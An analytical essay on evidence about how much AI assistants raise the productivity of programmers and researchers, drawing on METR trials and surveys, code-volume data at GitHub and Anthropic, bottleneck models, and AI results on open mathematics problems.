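Applications to start a business have risen too, but the connection with AI is weaker. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026) reports, using figures from the trading firm Citadel Securities, that Americans filed 5.6 million applications in 2025. Applications have risen by 24% since ChatGPT's launch, or about 7% a year over three years, and have grown most strongly in the industries most exposed to AI.

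Filing an application to start a business takes little effort, and many applications never lead to a working business. Wink (2026), in *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies*, reports that solo filings have doubled since 2019, while the number of full-time business owners has stayed flat and fewer applicants plan to hire. So most of the additional businesses are probably sidelines. The period since 2019 also includes the pandemic and three years before ChatGPT was released.

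Solo founders have also become more common. Huxiu's *AI时代一人公司崛起* (2026) cites figures from Carta, a company that keeps ownership records for start-ups. The share of new start-ups with a single founder rose from 23.7% in 2019 to 36.3% in the first half of 2025. Coding agents had barely arrived by then, so they can't explain much of the increase. The figures are also a poor count of one-person companies, because a solo founder may have 50 employees.

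These solo-founder start-ups received only 14.7% of venture capital, or roughly a third as much per company as start-ups with several founders. Huxiu thinks this shows that investors are behind the times. Investors may equally find solo founders' companies less promising, and a founder who uses AI instead of hiring engineers may not need the money.

The fall in hiring plans is just as ambiguous. It could mean that AI is doing the work of a company's first employees, or that the companies are sidelines that will never earn enough to pay anyone. Revenue data would help us distinguish the two. Bilanz's *Der Aufstieg von Millionen-Dollar-Unternehmen mit nur einem Mitarbeiter* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, is about million-dollar companies with a single worker. But to know whether AI has made such companies more common, we would need to know how many one-person companies pass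 a given revenue each year and how many don't.

### What more papers mean for each reading

Whether AI assistants help as much as a gifted person depends mainly on how much the additional papers are worth. Suppose a mathematician who used to write one paper a year now writes two. If the second paper is as good as the first, the value of the year's work doubles, an uplift of 2, which is what a full-time gifted helper might provide. If it is worth 40% as much, the uplift is 1.4, the lowest estimate for such a helper. If it is worth a tenth as much, the uplift is 1.1, and an occasional eminent coauthor would have helped as much.

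The number of mathematics papers has risen enough to be consistent with AI helping as much as a gifted person would. Doubters can still argue that the extra papers may be worth little. The evidence on quality gives them some support, but it is indirect, and much of it comes from before 2026 or from other fields. In most other subjects, the rise is too small for AI to have doubled the output of researchers who use it seriously, unless they are a minority.

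The extra papers also take up other people's time. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators. A paper can be worth writing for an author who needs publications to get a job, even if it does the field more harm than good.

The evidence gives less support to the user reading, that AI makes ordinary researchers perform like gifted ones. If it did, the rise in submissions should have brought many excellent papers by people nobody had heard of, and Zhou's journal club would have had plenty to discuss. Some such papers exist, like the outsider's counterexample to the conjecture on natural latents, but there is no sign that they are common. The reading is more plausible for a good scientist who writes poor English, because AI supplies the one skill they lacked.

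Weak papers are less informative about how able assistants are, because an able assistant can still write a dull paper when asked for one. But a gifted person given the same request would quite often have said the paper wasn't worth writing.

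## What trials and surveys find about the size of the gain

The number of apps and papers can rise for many reasons, so it doesn't show what the same people would have produced without AI. A *randomised controlled trial* gives a better estimate because chance decides which people or tasks get AI, so a large difference between the two groups probably comes from the AI. But trials take months, and AI has improved so quickly that the most careful trials tested assistants that are now far out of date. Most of the evidence on the assistants of 2026 comes from asking people how much they gain.

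None of these studies included a gifted human helper, so we can only compare their results with the rough estimate that such a helper would multiply a researcher's output by 1.4 to 3.2.

### Experienced programmers in early 2025

Judge's coin-flipping experiment imitated a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

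The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Earlier studies counted outputs such as lines of code or accepted changes, which can rise without anyone getting more done. Here the developers described each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it, so the trial could measure how long the same kind of work took with and without AI.

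Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. That is a speed uplift of about 0.84 (1 ÷ 1.19). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting an average saving of 39% and 54 machine learning researchers predicting 38%.

The slowdown is odd because nobody had to use AI. Developers who knew when it would help could have used it only then and been no slower than before. They must have kept using it on tasks where it slowed them down.

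Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Some found working with AI less tiring, which may be why it felt faster. Their predictions for individual tasks matched the actual times fairly well (a correlation of about 0.6), but they misjudged how AI affected those times.

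Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that the developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the slowdown was indeed larger on the tasks they knew best. Another was that the AI didn't know the projects' unwritten rules. The researchers warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a lot.

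A gifted newcomer might also have slowed these developers down at first, since explaining a million-line project can easily take longer than a two-hour task. So the trial suggests that early-2025 AI helped these developers less than a gifted person who already knew the project would have, but it doesn't show that the AI was worse than the same person would have been on their first day.

### Why the follow-up is hard to interpret

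METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). This is equivalent to working 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast, but both intervals include zero change.

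METR (2026) thinks these figures are probably a poor guide to how much AI really helped. By then many developers relied on coding agents, and this distorted the results in several ways:

- **Some developers refused to take part.** More of them than before were unwilling to do half their work without AI. If they were the people who gained most from it, the measured gain is too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.
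- **Others held back tasks.** Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. This also makes the measured gain too small.
- **Some tasks went unfinished.** A few developers were less likely to complete a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one completed none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, work without AI looks faster than it was, and the measured gain is again too small.
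- **Developers did other work while they waited.** People using agents often switched to an unrelated task until the agent finished, then struggled to say how long each task had taken. Counting all the waiting time would make the gain look too small, but forgetting time spent checking the agent's work would make it look too large.
- **AI changed the work itself.** Some developers chose tasks that suited agents, so the gain in speed may overstate the gain in value. The quality of the finished work could also differ, for example in how many tests developers wrote, and that could bias the result either way.

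METR considers the first two problems the most serious, so it treats the estimates as a likely lower bound on the speed-up.

The true figure might be higher than these estimates, but it is hard to know by how much. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found an overall speed-up of 6%. The speed-up was 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The developer who seemed to gain most had a speed-up of 25%. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing from the data, and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable part of it. Even then, the speed-up was about 20%, which is below the range for a gifted helper.

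But this correction relies on tasks that people were willing to do without AI, and the tasks they held back could be very different. Suppose a developer submits tasks that would take 40 hours without AI, and AI cuts the time by 6%, to 37.6 hours. The developer also holds back one task that would take 20 hours without AI and two with it. Together, the work would take 60 hours without AI and 39.6 with it, a speed uplift of about 1.5. So a single task left out of the trial could bring the speed uplift into the gifted helper's range. The value uplift might be much smaller, because the developer might not have thought that task was worth 20 hours.

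One way to avoid these refusals is to give everyone AI and randomly assign which model they get. METR did this in the November 2026 pilot with the model-training script, where people worked about 1.8 times as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. The pilot didn't measure how fast people worked without AI, but if Opus 4.6 had made them, say, 1.5 times as fast on that task, Fable 5 would have made them 2.7 times as fast. A 1.8-fold difference is big for two models released in the same year, although the pilot covered only one task, where it is easy to check whether the script runs faster.

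### Unrequested feedback for scientists

The largest trial in science tested whether AI could provide criticism, which seems to be what researchers miss most when they lose a helpful colleague. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, used 31,020 papers that scientists in 150 fields had posted to arXiv in the first half of 2024. They emailed authors a private link to AI-written comments, title suggestions and a grammar check for about half the papers, chosen at random, and sent nothing for the rest.

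Over the next month, the papers whose authors received the email had 12.55% more revisions. Few authors revise a paper in any given month, so this was an increase of only 0.005 revisions per paper, or about nine revisions for every 200 papers instead of eight.

The extra revisions were not mainly corrections of grammar or formatting, and if anything, authors made more changes to the content. But Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the papers got better, and they cannot rule out that some authors revised only because an email reminded them of their paper. They think this is unlikely to explain the whole effect, partly because the authors also used AI about 5% more in their later papers, judging by software that looks for AI-written text. But an email about AI feedback could have encouraged that even if the feedback was poor.

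The effect seemed to come mostly from less established authors. Revisions rose by about 20% among authors with fewer well-cited papers and by 19% among those early in their careers. There was no clear effect among senior or highly cited authors, or for papers with any contacted author working in an English-speaking country. These authors may already have colleagues who read their drafts. But a clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another doesn't prove that the effects differ.

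The trial is probably weak evidence of how useful AI feedback can be. It used 2024 models, authors received the comments one to five months after posting their papers, and the figures include people who never opened the email. A brilliant stranger who sent unrequested comments that late might not have persuaded many authors to revise either. An author who asks an assistant for criticism while still planning a study can do much more with the answer.

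### Novices in a biology laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI could give beginners practical laboratory skills (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best AI models of the time. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, including growing human cells and assembling DNA, and had to work out the methods themselves. The researchers chose tasks that resemble parts of the process of making dangerous viruses because they wanted to know whether AI might help untrained people make them.

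Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that AI would more than double the success rate, from 19% to 40%. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted a similar relative increase, from 12% to 27%.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, since it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Some results suggested that AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% without, and they did so about six days sooner. People with AI also got further through most of the steps in the other tasks. An analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but the true figure could plausibly be from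 0.74 to 2.62.

In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials, and beginners were unlikely to notice. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching someone. People who used AI more did no better than those who used it less.

The programmers in METR's first trial still thought AI had helped them after it had slowed them down. But the novices who had AI became less convinced that it was helping between the second and eighth weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Perhaps this is because it is easier to see that cells have died than to judge how long a bug took to fix.

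### What people report in 2026

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and other technical workers about their gains from AI. Half of them regularly used Claude Code.

It is hard to estimate how much value you would have produced without AI, so the survey included several versions of the question. In one, respondents estimated how many people with their skills and knowledge, but no AI, their team would need to replace them. In another, they estimated how many months they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's.

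The copies question is useful because it compares AI with people. Someone who answers "two" is saying that AI adds as much as a second copy of themselves would. A gifted helper who doubled a researcher's output would also add as much as the researcher produces alone. METR expected higher answers to the copies question than to the months question, because two people have to divide the work and keep each other informed, so a second copy adds less than the first. But the answers were not clearly higher, which suggests that many people gave a general impression of how helpful AI was rather than working through each question.

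The median answers for value ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording, and the median for speed was 3. METR had expected an even wider gap between value and speed.

#### Whether to believe the answers

Respondents also estimated, from memory, their gain in March 2025, and the median was 1.3. Developers in METR's first trial had expected about the same gain at the time, but AI was slowing them down. The respondents were mostly other people doing other work, so AI may really have helped them. But there is no sign in their estimates that people have since noticed the mistake.

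The developers thought AI had made them about 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overestimated by the same factor, their real gains in value would be about 0.9 to 1.3 instead of 1.4 to 2. This correction is probably too large, because agents now do whole tasks that the tools of early 2025 could not, and people are less likely to imagine a gain that large. Still, an error of the size METR has already measured would be enough to put the survey's figures below the gifted helper's range.

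METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR leans towards the explanation that the staff knew about the earlier trial and adjusted their estimates to account for it. They may also have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well.

Seven respondents said AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable on two or more of the questions. METR looked into all seven:

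- Two had work that METR could see in public, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains.
- Another two described successes that didn't fit METR's sense of what agents could do.
- One really did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity more than value.
- The remaining two had given too little information to judge.

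The review was a small version of the search for missing results, and it found much what doubters would predict. But it looked at the most extreme of 349 answers, which are especially likely to be wrong, so it doesn't show that someone who reported a doubling was mistaken.

The people who answered may also be unusual. Only about 2% of those METR emailed took part, and people with strong opinions about AI were probably more likely to respond. In answer to another question, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. This fits a fairly large gain, but nobody had to pay, and when a worker gets more done, the employer is usually the one who benefits.

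### How the results compare with a gifted helper

| Study | AI models | What it measured | Uplift (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with experienced programmers | Early 2025 | Speed | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) |
| Follow-up, returning programmers | Late 2025 | Speed | 1.22 (0.92–1.61) |
| Follow-up, new programmers | Late 2025 | Speed | 1.04 (0.92–1.18) |
| Trial with biology novices | Mid-2025 | Success on a typical task | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |
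| Survey of technical workers | Early 2026 | Value, by their own estimate | 1.4–2 |
| Survey of technical workers | Early 2026 | Speed, by their own estimate | 3 |

On the help reading, the trials with programmers suggest that the assistants of 2025 fell short of a gifted helper, at least for experienced people working on their own projects. The follow-up leaves some doubt because it missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. If people's own estimates are right, the assistants of early 2026 had reached the lower half of the range, and possibly the single best guess of 2, but they had not reached the range if people still overestimated their gains as much as in 2025.

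The table doesn't cover the assistants of December 2026, which are much better. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a later METR estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that is the pace of a whole company with enormous computing power, not the gain to one researcher.

Studies of people using AI are weak evidence about an assistant's ability, because a capable assistant can still be hard to work with. In METR's first trial, developers took longer to finish their tasks when they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet available. Yet in separate early tests, an agent running the same model by itself could often get the main part of those tasks working, although it left out things like documentation and tests.

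The biology trial offers an unusually direct test of whether AI makes ordinary people perform like gifted ones. If it did, natural ability should matter less among people with access to AI. Participants had taken a test of nonverbal reasoning, and among those without AI, higher scorers were more likely to succeed at growing cells, with an odds ratio of 1.95. Among those with AI, the odds ratio was almost the same, at 1.84. The trial therefore found no evidence that AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker reasoners, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference, and the models were those of mid-2025.

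## Whether human bottlenecks cap the gain

An assistant can greatly speed up one part of a researcher's work and still barely increase what the researcher finishes, because the other parts take as long as before. Doubters use this to explain why the gains people feel don't turn into results, while supporters use it to explain why poor results don't necessarily mean the assistants are weak.

Two estimates from 2026 differ on how much these bottlenecks matter. Among programmers on GitHub, about eight times as much code was associated with only 20% more releases. By one calculation, eight times as much code made researchers at Anthropic nearly three times as productive.

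### How a large speed-up shrinks

Suppose a study takes 40 weeks, 20 for programming and 20 for everything else. An assistant that makes the programming ten times as fast cuts the study to 22 weeks, a 1.8-fold speedup. Even instant programming would leave 20 weeks, so the speedup can never exceed twofold. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) applies it to the company's own work, where human review became a new bottleneck once staff started producing much more code.

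The law assumes that every study needs the same mix of programming and other work, but researchers can often change the mix. Someone who can get plenty of code written might run 50 versions of an analysis instead of spending a week working out which is best. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, just as extra bicycle wheels are useless without more frames. Below one, a shortage of either input still limits the output, while above one, enough of the other input can make up for the shortage.

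A *production function* is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Demirer and colleagues use one with a constant elasticity of substitution for each step between writing code and publishing software. If AI multiplies the code going into a step by *A*, and people put the same effort into that step as before, the step's output is multiplied by

[*w* × *A*^ρ + (1 − *w*)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

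Here σ is the elasticity, and the weight *w* measures how much the step depends on code. If *w* is 0.75, the first 1% of extra code raises output by 0.75%.

To estimate these numbers, Demirer and colleagues used autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Any gain at a later step must therefore have been passed along from the extra code. The best fit was a weight of 0.75 and an elasticity of 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete users changed 3.28 times as many lines of code, so the calculation for the next step, the number of files they worked on, goes like this:

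1. 3.28^(−3) = 0.028
2. 0.75 × 0.028 + 0.25 = 0.271
3. 0.271^(−1/3) ≈ 1.54

With unlimited code, the first term would be zero and the answer would be 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. Tripling the code gives developers most of the gain that unlimited code would.

Repeating the calculation gives a prediction for every later step. The table shows these predictions for autocomplete and for interactive agents, assuming that the agents, like autocomplete, help only with writing code.

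| Increase in | Autocomplete, predicted | Autocomplete, actual | Interactive agents, predicted | Interactive agents, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% | 58% | 187% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% | 32% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% | 20% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The agents did much better than predicted, so they must have helped with more than writing code. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards later steps as the tools improve.

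The ceiling on the gain is sensitive to the elasticity. With the same weight, unlimited code would multiply the next step's output by at most 1.59 if the elasticity is 0.25, by 4 if it is 0.5 and by 64 if it is 0.75. At 1 or above there is no ceiling. The estimate of 0.25 implies a low ceiling, but it comes from fitting two numbers to five results for people who subscribed to autocomplete in 2022. Demirer and colleagues call their model "highly stylized" and the evidence suggestive.

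The formula also assumes that people spend none of the time they save on the later steps. A developer who saves ten hours of typing would presumably spend some of them on testing.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude was writing more than 80% of that code. The company warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

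In July, Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold increase meant for researcher uplift. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI speeds up nothing else. With an elasticity of 1,

researcher uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

This hardly changes even if code and other work are poor substitutes for each other, because Kwa starts from how much code people chose to produce, rather than how fast they can write it.

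If the elasticity is low, extra code is soon of little use, and researchers should spend less time coding. They could then have produced eight times as much only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would leave them a lot of time for everything else. If the elasticity is high, they should spend nearly all their time coding, so a modest speed-up is enough to explain the same output. Each case combines a large effect with a small one, and the uplift comes out about the same:

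| Elasticity | Speed-up in coding needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The agreement is partly luck. When the amount of code grows by a factor of *M*, a small change in the elasticity has an effect proportional to (ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*, which is zero when *M* is about 7.4, close to the eightfold increase here.

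The share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable. If the share were a third, the uplift would be 2. An ecologist who spends one day a week on code would get an uplift of 8^0.2, or about 1.5, even if AI multiplied their code output by eight. So the estimate for Anthropic doesn't simply carry over to research in general.

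#### What could bring the uplift below 2

When researchers spend half their time coding, the uplift falls to 2 if the amount of useful code has risen fourfold instead of eightfold. Half of the increase would have to be illusory, and Kwa considers several ways this could happen.

AI may write more code for the same task. In METR's first trial with programmers, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa's rough central figure is 1.83, which would cut the eightfold increase to 4.4 and the uplift to about 2.1. But longer code probably can't explain most of the growth. Code per person at Anthropic had reached 2.5 times its old level by late 2025, when AI was already writing most of it. It rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters, and Kwa doesn't think the newer models write much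 longer code for the same task.

Some of the code may also come from "Cadillac tasks" that add little value. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming how all the tasks in a project depend on each other and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. Such code should at least be worth the time people spend on it, unless they write it mainly for fun.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Together, these would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6. Rush still thinks an uplift of 2 is plausible for a single researcher, but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from one measurement.

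Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, below the simple estimate of 2.83, mainly because AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than code where a mistake could ruin an expensive experiment. The guess leaves out any help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise to 3.2.

### Why progress at Anthropic had not doubled

In April 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Mythos Preview was roughly doubling the pace of its AI research, a threshold set in the company's safety policy. In the model's *system card*, the safety report that accompanied it, Anthropic put the acceleration "well short of" a doubling, as quoted by Kwa. Yet technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive.

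Both can be true, because AI research also depends on computing power. Greenblatt's rough formula implies that Kwa's uplift of 2.83 would make research only 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast if computing power stayed the same.

Greenblatt sets out the formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), which includes a step that Kwa leaves out. Better methods account for only about two-thirds of AI progress. The rest comes from training models with more computing power, which faster researchers don't supply. Overall progress would therefore be about 1.5 times as fast (2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3).

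The exponent is a guess, and Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make research between 1.4 and 2.1 times as fast. Redwood thinks an uplift of about 5 would be enough to double the pace of progress, while Anthropic estimated that it would take around 40, about ten times the uplift Anthropic observed.

Anthropic's statement is therefore weak evidence of how much AI helps each researcher. If the company is right about computing power, progress would not double even if AI made each researcher ten times as productive.

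The system card has more direct evidence that people were overestimating the gain. In the first weeks, staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than or different from what people had first thought. Some apparent discoveries turned out to be the model reliably carrying out a human's plan. Redwood's own low-confidence guess in April was an uplift of only 1.55.

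### Why the two estimates disagree

Interactive agents led GitHub developers to change 8.4 times as many lines of code, which is close to Anthropic's multiple of eight. If those developers had also spent half their time coding, Kwa's simple formula would give them an uplift of 2.9. But their releases rose by only 20%.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, while Kwa thinks anything below 0.5 is implausible. With an elasticity of 0.25, Kwa's model still gives an uplift of about 2.5, but its other implications are absurd. AI would have to make coding about 270 times as fast, and researchers would spend only 1.5% of their time coding.

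A more important difference is that the time people save never reaches the later steps in the GitHub formula, while in Kwa's, researchers immediately move it to whatever is now most useful. Real people probably fall somewhere in between.

The two elasticities also describe different choices. One is between code and the effort of getting it through the next step, such as review. More code can't make up for a missing review, so a low elasticity makes sense. The other is between coding as a whole and the rest of research, where people have more room to adjust. A researcher can run extra experiments instead of thinking harder about which one to run, although this works less well when each experiment is expensive.

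Finally, neither estimate measures the value of the finished work. Demirer and colleagues model the quality of released software, but they observe only whether a release occurred. Kwa doesn't observe any results. The 2.83 is what the extra code should be worth if each new line is as good as an old one and researchers spend their time well.

Research value is the better measure, because many researchers never release software and a good analysis may need only a few lines of code. But so far it has to be inferred. The release figure of 1.2 probably understates the gain, and Kwa's simple calculation of 2.8 probably overstates it. Within that range, an assistant could help much less than a gifted person or could help more.

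### A company that doubled its code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a human bottleneck at a software company, following 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 submitted in early 2025. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared how developers' output changed after they started using it with how output changed over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, and the data aren't enough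 to tell whether AI caused it. AI could therefore have multiplied output by anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.1.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers probably weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to game the public target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers submitted more new features and bug fixes, not just routine maintenance. He and colleagues did not measure what the added code accomplished, so the gain in value could still be small.

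Meanwhile, the company's total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many. People stopped keeping up:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

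Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and they did not seem to need more bug fixes after AI-written changes. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but hard-to-maintain code can take years to cause problems.

So human review became less of a bottleneck. A formula that holds human effort fixed can't account for a company that hands some of the reviewing to AI and accepts less human review. Researchers can do the same, but it is riskier for them because customers will usually complain about a broken product, whereas an unnoticed error in an analysis may be published as a finding.

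It is less clear that AI has reduced review elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. The share of pull requests that people reviewed was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use than for the rest. But the gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for most of it.

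### Whether a gifted person would meet the same bottlenecks

A shortage of computing power, like a slow ethics committee, would limit a gifted human helper as much as an AI. If every researcher at Anthropic had a human helper who doubled their output, research would go only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. Anthropic also says in the system card that doubling its staff would fall far short of doubling the rate of progress. The lack of acceleration at the company is therefore not evidence that its AI helps less than gifted people would.

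Review is different because a gifted helper can check the code, test it and decide whether it is ready. The table shows how much difference this makes by applying the GitHub formula to a single step, with the same weight and elasticity as before. It assumes that a helper can double the effort that goes into coding, reviewing or both.

| Who helps | Code | Effort on reviewing it | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
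| AI writes code | 3.28 times | unchanged | 1.54 times |
| AI writes unlimited code | unlimited | unchanged | 1.59 times |
| Gifted person only reviews | unchanged | 2 times | 1.09 times |
| Gifted person does both | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| AI writes code and gifted person reviews | 3.28 times | 2 times | 2.67 times |

A person who doubles both kinds of work adds more than an AI that writes unlimited code, so the supporters' argument only partly succeeds. Weak final output suggests that the AI helps less than a gifted person would when the bottleneck is work that person would have taken over, but not when it is something neither could control, such as a shortage of chips.

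The last row suggests that a gifted person would be worth more to someone who already has AI than to someone who doesn't. With no AI, a person who only reviews raises output by 9%. With AI writing the code, the same person raises it by 73%, from 1.54 to 2.67. The exact numbers depend on a rough formula, but skilled reviewers should become more valuable whenever code is plentiful and can't replace review.

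An assistant can also give a researcher more to check. In one example from the system card, a user asked Mythos Preview to write a tutorial on adapting programs to a different kind of chip. The user found four factual errors in one session, some of them after asking the model to check its facts. A gifted colleague makes mistakes too, but a researcher soon learns which parts of that person's work to check. Anthropic still judged the later Mythos 5.1 to be well below its human researchers and engineers.

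AI can relieve some of these bottlenecks itself. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot's website. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the review is useful, but it would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

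Reviewing code is also one of the easier bottlenecks to relieve, because running a program shows whether it crashes. Deciding what to pursue is harder, and Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas, tools and simulations than they have time for. Unless AI can help with that choice as well as a gifted person would, producing more ideas, tools and simulations will add less and less.

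## How AI does on the parts of research where gifted people stand out

A researcher who already has a coding agent doesn't need a gifted person to write code. But a gifted person might also solve a problem that no one else could, invent a method, see which experiment to run next, or explain in the first week why a question isn't worth asking. The researcher could also usually trust what they said.

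AI is now far better than any person at solving open problems in mathematics, and it can match specialists at designing some kinds of experiment. The evidence is much less favourable on invention, choice of questions and reliability. In most of these tests a model works alone, so they are only indirect evidence of how much it would help a researcher.

### Solving open problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December, 32 of the top 100 fell, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

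The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the spacing of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it on 20 November with the help of internal Claude models.

Six weeks earlier, a model at OpenAI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, which says that certain points connected with the primes, called zeros, all lie on the centre line of a strip. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a sliver at the strip's edges, and the model excluded them from a quarter of it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how people can check the 199-page proof. OpenAI supplied a computer-checked version in Lean, which states the theorem in nine lines using a standard definition, so readers can easily see that the computer checked the right claim. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions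 to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought such a result was "complete science fiction".

OpenAI published this proof on 6 October with hundreds of others, covering 372 open problems. Another of the proofs settles whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, a variant of a question David Hilbert asked in 1900. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

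Such results are also surprisingly cheap. In August, OpenAI announced ten results from an early version of Astra and said the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. This seems to be the total for all ten, but Willison took it to mean up to $2,000 each. For the October results, Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly $100 to $1,000 each, although the proof about the primes must have cost much more.

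Solving even one famous problem in a career would be a good result for a person of one-in-a-thousand ability. AI may therefore already be more useful than any gifted helper to a mathematician with a precise question.

#### How often it fails

Willison noticed that OpenAI's August announcement left out how many problems the model had failed to solve. Someone replying on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of those it tried.

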